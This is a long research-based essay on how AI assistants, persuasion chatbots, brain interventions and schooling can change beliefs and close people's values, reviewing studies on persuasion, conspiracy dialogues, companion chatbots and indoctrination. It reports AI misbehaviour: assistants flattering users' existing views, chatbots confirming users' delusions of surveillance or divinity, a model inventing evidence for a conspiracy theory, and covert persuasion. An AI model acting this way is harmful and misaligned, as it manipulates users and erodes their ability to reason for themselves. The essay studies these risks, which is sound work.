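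Closed values would also be easier to defend against persuasion. Dai points out that someone who is sure of her values can tell her AI to block every message that might change them. Someone still working hers out can't do that without giving up conversations she needs. Barnes also expects parents to restrict their children to approved material for fear that another group's AI will manipulate them. In an extreme case, society would split into groups that barely communicate.

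This process has limits. Cutting a creed's members off from outsiders makes it harder for them to recruit, and followers of rival creeds can buy the same tools. The values that spread most easily will also probably resemble ones that people already find attractive, so selection seems unlikely to produce a world devoted to something nobody has ever cared about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill go further and suggest that some ideas might be so potent that most people who considered them would adopt them and be unable to give them up. They compare such ideas to "epistemic black holes", Boudry and Hofhuis's term for belief systems that explain away missing evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill name no examples, and there are no clear ones in history. Nearly everyone alive has heard of both Christianity and Islam, but neither has half of them as followers. That is some reassurance about ideas people have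 come up with so far, but less about ideas an AI might find by searching through millions of candidates.

#### Assistants that agree with their users

AI could also help people hold on to mistaken beliefs. Barnes traces the problem to how developers train it. Anyone can say whether an answer convinced them, but it may take an expert to say whether the answer was correct, so the first kind of feedback is much cheaper to collect. An assistant trained on it will learn to give users strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the arguments against it. This can happen even if the company doesn't care what its users believe and only wants them to keep paying.

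Bostrom and Shulman expect that if accurate AI systems concluded that the core factual claims of some faith were false, believers might reject those systems and demand ones "crafted to believe as required". Each group could then have its own AI adviser, and each adviser would have a reason to teach its users to distrust the others. Advisers that made bad predictions about elections or share prices would still lose trust. But an adviser could gain trust by becoming excellent at forecasting while defending the same values forever, because a value can't be proved wrong by an election result.

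#### Narrow measures

In a milder version of the problem, people stop thinking about a value because a device or institution has supplied a simpler one. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long holiday in Europe with a friend who turned down the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that the couple ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their Fitbits gave them a daily number for steps, but they had no such number for friendship.

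Nguyen's "value capture" happens when someone adopts a ready-made value like this without adapting it to their own life, and lets it dominate their decisions. It can be voluntary. When US law schools had no national ranking, applicants had to read about them, visit, and think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose research Nguyen draws on, found that once *US News* began ranking the schools, most applicants just wanted to get into the highest-ranked one they could.

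These people's values are not closed in the way the believer's are, because nobody forbids them to reconsider. But a measure directs attention, and someone who focuses only on a step count is less likely to notice what it leaves out. Nguyen calls this further stage "value collapse". White builds on the term and argues that value collapse explains the harm done by recommendation systems better than the idea that they control people. AI could make value collapse worse by applying a measure more thoroughly than a person would. For example, a manager reading job applications sometimes comes across an odd one and realises she has been looking for the wrong thing. Software that sorts the applications by her original criteria would reject the odd one before she saw it.

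Nguyen describes how a person can recover from value capture. Someone who uses a Fitbit to get healthier can stop after a few months, ask whether they feel any better, and throw it away if they don't. This is harder when the measure has changed how a person applies a value but not how they describe it. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about wisdom but judge whether she has achieved any by counting citations, so she will also look at citations when she checks whether her work is going well.

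#### Help that goes too far

Dai's suspicion that human values fail in unfamiliar conditions applies even when the AI is trying to help and nobody is profiting from a bad measure. AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral thinking couldn't keep up.

Even asking people what they want could cause trouble. Suppose an AI shows a man descriptions of possible lives and keeps refining the ones he rates highest. His ratings reflect both how good each life would be for him and quirks of his judgement. The quirks won't matter much if he is choosing among ten lives, but among ten million, the top-rated life is likely to be one that happens to suit his quirks extremely well, and he will feel strongly drawn to it.

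He might notice that something is off. People can reason about their reactions, and this has worked tolerably well in cities and laboratories that their ancestors could not have imagined. It works less well when they badly want a particular conclusion, as he now does. A bad choice of this sort is not necessarily closed, but it becomes closed if the life he picks includes a kind of contentment that removes any wish to look at the alternatives. A search for whatever he rates highest might well favour such a life.

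### Editing minds directly

Except for the lawyer's treatment and the party's procedure, all these routes work through what a person sees, hears and chooses, which leaves some chance to object along the way. Direct editing of a mind may leave no such chance. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects this to be clearest for digital minds, whose beliefs and preferences would be stored in code or in the numerical weights of a neural network. Someone who understood these well enough could change one preference without affecting the rest. For human brains, the equivalent would be changing neurons and the chemical systems that carry signals between them, which MacAskill thinks may eventually become possible. The editor could be the person herself, an employer, a government or a thief. If the edit also removed the wish to reverse it, a friend would have no inner conflict to appeal to.

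Even an attacker who couldn't edit a digital mind might be able to experiment on a stolen copy. The attacker could start the copy from a saved state, try an argument on it, then restore the saved state and try another. The copy wouldn't become suspicious, because it would remember none of the earlier attempts. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. An attacker who tries 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then present only that one to the original. Bostrom and Shulman add that the attacker could use the same argument against every other copy of that mind. Humans evolved some defence against liars, but not against liars who could test thousands of arguments on them and erase their memory of each attempt.

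Attackers could profit from hacking or replacing a population of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an invader who massacres a human population also destroys its output, whereas someone who attacks digital minds in this way can leave the hardware intact and take over the output. The victims' values would then disappear without anyone having persuaded them to adopt new ones.

Experimenting on copies requires digital minds, which may never exist in the relevant form. Copies that have led different lives for a while may also stop responding alike. Precise editing requires knowing how a mind stores a value such as loyalty or kindness, and what else would change with it. A clumsy edit might leave someone confused or damaged, and their friends would notice.

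## How far can present technology change beliefs and values?

One conversation with a chatbot can move people's views on a political issue by around ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of that change fades within months. Researchers know much less about whether technology can change what people care about, and very little about whether it can make them unwilling to reconsider their views. Opinions are easier to study because researchers can ask people for them before and after a conversation, whereas it may take years to see what a person values.

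### Opinions on political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasive chatbots. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statement again. Their ratings shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no such conversation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written.

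The AI was most persuasive when it supplied a lot of facts. Telling it to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral outlook, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the AI information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can persuade people by finding each person's weak spot, at least when it has only nine minutes and a few personal details. The assistant in the first case, by contrast, had years, and it knew about the man's taxes, his friends and his mother's illness.

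Developers can also train an AI to persuade. In 2021, Barnes imagined a company paying for 30 million conversations for this training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used about 56,000 to train a model that predicts which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade the listener most. Choosing replies this way made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only 0.6 points more. It raised one small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A sect with a modest budget could therefore have an AI roughly as persuasive as a large company's.

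Most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 of the AI's claims and rated 81% of them accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to argue from facts, and in 78% when given other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had started out opposed by 26.5, with about 30% of its claims wrong. The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more errors but persuaded no better.

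A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with competitive debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' views by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The AI moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

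The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Listeners were bad at noticing errors, and their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

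In all these experiments, the conversation was about the issue itself, whereas the man in the first case talks to his assistant about other things and it influences him in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to his situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Other people had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

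This is strong evidence against the fear that an assistant can quietly convert its users on a political question. Even if the effect grew by a point every eight weeks and never faded, it would reach only 13 points after two years. But the participants may have heard very little of the argument, since an economic policy may seldom come up when people want recipes and help with spreadsheets. Besides arguing, the assistant in the first case also picks the articles he reads and the friends he hears about, and the experiment didn't test either.

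Researchers have also tested chatbot persuasion before real elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris in 2024, and that others moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States.

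Chatbots can persuade people in experiments, so it is a little surprising that nobody has found evidence of them swinging an election. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that these experimental results have not carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects people to be much harder to influence in real life than in a study. One likely reason is that studies pay participants to spend fifteen minutes on arguments about housing policy, which few voters would do unpaid. This matters less for AI companions and assistants, which people already choose to talk to for hours.

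### Money and other behaviour

Because people can say they have changed their minds without acting on it, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also ran a test with real money. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI about 21p more.

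About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate and detected no effect of either kind of conversation. The AI had changed what people did with a pound at the time, but if it had made them care more about children abroad, one would expect them to give at least slightly more at the second opportunity.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

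Belief in a conspiracy theory resembles a closed value in that believers often have a ready explanation for contrary evidence. Psychologists had mostly thought argument was useless against such beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 American believers to describe a theory they accepted and their evidence for it. An AI then replied to each person's evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than it did among people who had talked to the AI about something neutral. More than a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer thought the theory more likely true than false.

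The change had not faded two months later. This is quite unlike what happened to opinions about policy.

| Conversation | Change straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British politics (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | about 10 points | 36% to 42% of the change after one month |
| AI on British policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
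| Human persuaders on the same policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too little to tell from zero |
| AI against a conspiracy theory (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | 16.8 points | no detectable fading after two months |

None of these researchers set out to explain the difference. The length of the wait before the follow-up may account for part of it. Another part may be that people keep hearing arguments about taxes from both sides, while someone who learns that a supposed proof of a faked moon landing has an ordinary explanation may never hear a reply to it.

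Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the method works whether or not people recognise that they are talking to an AI, so the arguments seem to matter more than who delivers them. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a version in which short dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. These are a harder test because they can be deeply tied to a person's religion, ethnicity or politics.

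*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, when there were few facts to argue with. Belief still fell by about 7 points. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution and asked open questions, such as what evidence would change the person's mind. The experiment can't show whether the questions caused the drop, but this approach is closer to prompting reflection than to winning an argument.

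The researchers then checked whether people had become less prone to conspiracy theories in general. Two months later, those who had talked to the AI about the first assassination attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second one. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation slightly reduced belief in conspiracies generally but had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting soon afterwards. If the AI had made people more reflective, one might expect a clearer pattern.

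These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes AI could help people leave a closed creed, but changing belief in a creed would be harder. In the 2024 study, belief fell least among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world, by about 6 points among those at the top of the scale. The theories also made claims about events, which can be checked against evidence such as photographs, but the teaching that doubt is a sin can't be checked this way. Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part and then typed replies to an opponent for eight minutes, whereas the child from the closed community, grown up and afraid of losing her family, might not open the first message.

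### Talking people into them

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then instructed an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant. GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards had similar effects.

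One man in the study was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave him invented evidence, his confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then had the AI correct what it had told him, and his confidence fell to 10%.

That last step was typical, since correction left the average person in the first experiment nearly 6 points below where they had started. So the AI gave people a false belief without making them resist correction. But the correction came within minutes, and the AI was instructed to argue for a theory, not to turn people against whoever might contradict it later. Someone who wanted people to resist correction would certainly do that, and would have months to do it. We would learn more from testing such a sustained attempt than from testing again how far a single chat can move someone.

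The experiments also found two limits. First, telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to less than 5 points, although the AI could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Second, people the AI had talked into a theory became only slightly more willing to post in its favour, while those it had talked out of one became much less willing. This would be a problem for an ideology that depends on its converts to spread it, at least when they were converted only minutes earlier.

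### Trust in the AI

There is little evidence on whether an assistant could become the source a person trusts most. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose after the conversation whichever side it had argued, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those it had misled and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of a theory. The people it misled also thought more highly of its arguments than the others did. This is probably because people like to hear that their suspicions were right. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but those who used it often were harder to persuade.

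Trust can also fall. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief they held. Some first read a short message saying the AI was biased against their party, and ChatGPT persuaded them 28% less. This is close to a laboratory test of Begby's evidential preemption. The warning had much less effect than the teacher's in the earlier example, but it was a single message from a stranger, whereas the believer in that example revered her teacher.

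No experiment has come near the most powerful persuader in Barnes's forecasts.

### Values and openness

Researchers who ask people about policies usually can't tell whether a person's values have changed or only their beliefs about the facts. Since chatbots persuade mostly by supplying facts, changes in belief are probably much more common than changes in values in these experiments.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring changes deeper than opinions on an issue. Their AI made some people's political attitudes more moderate, but it had only weak and inconsistent effects on their willingness to treat opponents as fair players in a democracy. AI can therefore change what someone thinks about an issue while leaving their view of the other side much the same.

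Confidence is another indirect measure, since a person with closed values is usually very sure of them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen some people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration and to weaken other people's. Trying to weaken views lowered confidence modestly, with the effect still present up to 21 days later, but trying to strengthen them did not raise confidence on average. If that holds more widely, argument from an AI tends to loosen opinions and would be a poor way to fix them in place. But people who already feel sure have little room to feel surer. Groups that keep their members for life also rely on guilt and the threat of losing one's family, which researchers could not ethically use in an experiment.

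Some researchers have measured willingness to reconsider more directly, and found that AI increased it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people read a message from the opposing side and believed that either an AI or a person had written it. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to the other position, more willing to look for further counterarguments, and less hostile to the position's supporters. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine because it won't gloat. The experiments tested the effect of one message, so they provide little evidence about the effects of talking to the same AI every evening for a year.

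### Months of ordinary use

The nearest thing to evidence on this comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read and classify the conversations, after checking the models' classifications against human ones on a sample.

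The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, take over the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. They rated a conversation as severe for value judgements if the user systematically handed moral judgement to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe in this sense. For distorted reality, 0.076% of conversations were severe, or about one in 1,300. These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that were severe for distorted reality.

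The risk was higher in the parts of life where values matter most. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of software conversations. In some relationship conversations, the AI called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what the user wanted. Users who sent AI-written messages sometimes regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" appears in one of the researchers' summaries.

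The researchers also looked for signs that these risks had resulted in harm. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no cases in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because Sharma and colleagues' main evidence of such harm was a user expressing regret or resentment. The man in the first case feels neither, so they would miss him. They would also miss him because they read each conversation separately, and his values changed over two years. They regard their figures as a probable lower bound.

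They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others. Training an AI on those ratings would encourage the problem, as Barnes had feared. Risky conversations became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different people were sending feedback.

#### Companions and loneliness

Friends are often the first to notice that someone's values have changed, so it matters whether chatbots replace them. Trials disagree on this.

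*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play games. After 21 days, it found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but with so few people, it could easily have missed a small one. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a much larger experiment that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier.

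*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to use it, and those whose social lives were already getting worse may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

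Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues asked 296 new university students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student, or keep a short journal for two weeks, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the students who texted a random peer became less lonely.

All four trials lasted a month or less and measured feelings and social life, so they would not have detected slow changes in values.

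#### Delusions

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can help to shield a belief from contrary evidence comes from people who are losing touch with reality. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the AI agreed, sometimes replying "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users ended up with theories that no evidence could disprove. In other conversations, the AI assured people that they really were prophets or gods.

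Here the AI invented very little. It usually agreed with what users already believed, and they came back with larger claims for it to agree with. The persuasion experiments tested a different process, so an AI's difficulty in strengthening people's opinions about housing may be a poor guide to how it can affect someone who is frightened and hasn't slept.

Nobody knows how often chatbots make people mentally ill who would otherwise have stayed well. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and reports of individual cases have followed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at around 800 million weekly users would be more than half a million people. But some people in a population that size will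 be psychotic in any given week, and people with mania tend to talk a great deal, including to chatbots. To tell whether chatbots caused the symptoms, researchers would need to know how the same people were doing before they started using chatbots.

### Acting on the brain

Medical treatment can already change some people's motives as an unintended side effect, without giving them any reasons to change.

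Deep brain stimulation sends current from a battery-powered device through electrodes implanted in the brain, usually to relieve Parkinson's disease. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and suddenly became devoted to Cash's music. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

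Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he got into financial trouble. Without it, he was clear-headed but could barely move. His doctors switched the device off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Like the believer, he accepted in advance that his mind would be different. But his doctors could always switch the device off and ask him again, whereas the believer has arranged things so that nobody can do this with her.

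Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked 27 German patients with Parkinson's disease and 23 of their carers about changes in personality after stimulation. About 22% of the patients and 44% of the carers noticed one. This fits the worry that people are bad at noticing changes in themselves, although the sample is too small to settle much. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that ethicists had built a large literature on a handful of cases. Parkinson's disease, the drugs for it, and the experience of suddenly being able to walk again can also change a person's character.

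The evidence on those drugs is better. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking dopamine agonists, which mimic the brain chemical dopamine, and in 6.9% of the others. A survey at a single point in time can't prove that the drugs caused the compulsions, but the compulsions often fade when doctors lower the dose, so the drugs are very likely responsible. A patient who has never placed a bet may lose her savings on slot machines without knowing that her medication is involved.

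Psychedelic drugs may change beliefs about the nature of the world. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed several hundred people before and after they took one. On average, people moved away from the view that reality is purely physical, and most of the changes were still there six months later. Patients in a separate clinical trial showed similar shifts. But people who sign up for a psychedelic ceremony often hope it will change their outlook, and they know whether they have taken the drug. Nayak and colleagues followed people who were planning to take psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. After taking it, users were more willing to attribute minds to animals and objects, but their belief in God hardly changed.

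Psychedelics might make people more willing to reconsider their views. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) gave psilocybin to about 50 volunteers and found that those who had a mystical experience scored higher afterwards on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, and still did more than a year later. The volunteers were healthy, many were already interested in spiritual matters, and they took the drug in a comfortable room with trained staff. A cult leader could use the same drug to make recruits receptive and then tell them what the experience meant.

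None of this comes close to installing a value of someone's choosing. The Dutch patient's doctors didn't select his mania, and nobody can prescribe a dopamine drug that causes gambling but never shopping. An electrode affects a very large number of cells, and no one knows which of them hold a person's loyalty to a party or a church. Present methods can make someone want things more strongly or leave them briefly suggestible, and other people may then take advantage of either effect.

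### The missing measurement

No study described here has measured a lasting loss of willingness to reconsider. Persuasion studies measure what people think, and trials of companions measure how people feel. The Stanford experiments measured openness, but only immediately afterwards. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret, but people who have become unwilling to reconsider won't feel it.

Researchers could test whether using an AI assistant makes people less willing to hear opposing views. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) offered people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate a chance to win money, with better odds if they read the other side's arguments. Most people gave up the better odds to avoid reading them. A researcher could make a similar offer before giving people an assistant and again a year later, and see whether more of them refused to read the other side's arguments.

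People with open values may also refuse to listen, because they are busy or know the subject well enough to expect to learn nothing. So the researcher should also give every participant two new pieces of evidence against their view, one strong and one weak. Someone with a firm but open conviction would change their view more in response to the strong evidence. Someone with closed values would dismiss both pieces, or become surer of their view after each. It would also help to ask a friend or relative of each participant the same questions about them, because the carers of Parkinson's patients noticed much more than the patients did.

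If 40% of people with an ordinary assistant agree to read the other side, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 35%. That is large but feasible, roughly the size of the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, which could have included such an offer at little extra cost. Deliberately trying to close people's minds would be unethical, so the researcher would have to compare products people already use, or assistants that differ only in how readily they agree with their users.

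Dropouts would be a particular problem. Costello, Pennycook and Rand lost 14% of their participants before the follow-up, and checked their result by assuming that everyone who dropped out had gone back to their old beliefs. That assumption would be too generous in a study of closed minds, because the people whose minds had closed might be the least willing to answer a stranger's questions about it.

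## How does this differ from ordinary indoctrination?

No experiment has yet shown a technology closing anyone's values to further reflection, but parents, schools, sects and governments have tried to do this for centuries. Their record gives some idea of how hard it is and what a new technology would have to do better.

Indoctrination is teaching that leaves people's beliefs or values resistant to reasons against them. According to *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007), Americans used "indoctrination" and "education" to mean the same thing until a decade or two into the twentieth century. In 1909, Elwood Cubberley wrote that schools should "implant" Anglo-Saxon ideas of law and order in the children of immigrants. The philosopher John Dewey and other Progressive educators objected to this kind of schooling because it made children docile, and the word has been pejorative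 ever since.

### Four attempts at a definition

Philosophers have tried to distinguish indoctrination from teaching by its content, method, intention, and result. *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination* (Huttunen, 2016) credits this division to the philosopher of education Ivan Snook.

Antony Flew and John Wilson defined indoctrination by its content. For Flew, it instils doctrines that are false or not known to be true, and his main example was Catholic schools. For Wilson, it instils beliefs that lack publicly acceptable evidence. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, tests this approach on a medieval scholar who teaches, on the best evidence of his day, that the earth is the centre of the universe. The doctrine is false and the Church depends on it, so Flew's definition counts the teaching as indoctrination, although the scholar is only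 mistaken. Wilson's definition excludes it because the scholar had evidence. Neither definition covers a teacher who drills pupils in a true doctrine and punishes them for asking why it is true.

Brian Crittenden's test was method, and he counted teaching as indoctrination if it breaks the rules of honest inquiry. But children learn their multiplication tables by rote, and hardly anyone objects. A teacher can also indoctrinate with arguments. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) describes pupils who learn that God exists, along with the standard proofs and a rebuttal to each objection. They can debate the subject well, but most people would still say they had been indoctrinated.

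Snook thought that teaching is indoctrination when the teacher intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that indoctrination doesn't require this intention. A teacher might sincerely hope that her pupils will think for themselves, yet mark down every essay that departs from the syllabus because the examiners will do the same. After ten years of such teachers, a pupil could be unable to take another view seriously. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) therefore treats indoctrination as the work of a whole system, in which many people with authority each contribute to a pupil's closed-mindedness. This account would also cover an AI assistant that drifted into promoting a creed without anyone at the company intending it.

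The remaining approach defines indoctrination by its result. Lopez points out that a man who became dogmatic after a stone hit him on the head would then count as indoctrinated. This problem is easy to fix by requiring that somebody taught him. Ranalli gives a harder case, a class of children who believe dogmatically that the earth is round and have never heard a flat-earther's arguments. If they are indoctrinated, it seems to have done them no harm.

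### Closed minds with and without strong feelings

The best-known account of this last kind comes from Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, and Siegel (2009) describes and criticises it in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*. According to Callan and Arena, someone holds a belief closed-mindedly if she can't or won't give due weight to reasons for a contrary belief because she is too attached to her belief being true. The belief has become part of who she is and why her life matters, so evidence against it feels like a threat to her. They add that closed-mindedness comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

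Siegel thinks the emotional attachment is only one possible cause of a more basic fault, holding a belief without regard to the evidence. In a school, the two usually occur together. But the believer who uses a technology to fix her faith in place could have the fault without the attachment. After the procedure, she might listen calmly to a critic, agree that he has a good argument, and still believe exactly what she did before. Under Callan and Arena's definition she would not be closed-minded, since she doesn't feel threatened, but under Siegel's she would. Siegel's is the better guide to technologies that act on a mind directly. Her friends might also miss the change, because people tend to judge whether someone is closed-minded by how angry they get when challenged.

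Lopez argues that indoctrination affects a person's values at least as much as their beliefs, and so shapes in advance what they will accept as evidence. The teacher's warning about accusers in the earlier example had much the same effect.

By these standards, both the child and the user of the AI assistant were indoctrinated. The believer ends up in much the same state, but the term doesn't apply to her because she already had the creed and did the rest to herself.

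### The child's right to an open future

Adults can wrong a child today by taking away a choice she won't be ready to make for years. In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children therefore have a "right to an open future". A six-year-old can't choose a career or a religion for herself, but her parents can raise her so that by twenty she has only one option. Feinberg thought of such rights as held in trust until the child is old enough to use them.

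One of his examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed that high school would draw them away from the faith. A local court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the case would decide the children's future and only one of them had testified about what she wanted.

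Nobody can keep every future open for a child. A child who spends her afternoons at the piano won't become a gymnast, and parents who refuse to pass on any religion have also made a choice for their child. Lopez goes further and argues that closing some futures can be valuable.

A narrower right is easier to defend. Parents inevitably give a child her first language and her first ideas about God, but they don't have to teach her that doubt is a sin. By this test, an Amish childhood does better than the one in the third case. The Amish baptise people as young adults, at their own request, and in most communities those who leave before baptism stay in contact with their families. Leaving with eight years of schooling is still hard, which is roughly what worried Feinberg.

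### What schools have achieved

Nazi Germany put more effort than most states into shaping children's values. In the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth, 45 of the 105 pages covered racial ideology. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the organisation, remembered swallowing his daily nationalism "as naturally as our morning milk".

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to measure how much of the effect of Nazi indoctrination remained. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave strongly hostile answers to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, compared with about 4% of the whole sample. Those born in the 1930s were at most 15 when the war ended, and had since lived for half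 a century under governments that condemned what they had learned. The surveys may understate the effect, because they found no excess of committed anti-Semites among men born in the 1920s, probably because many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

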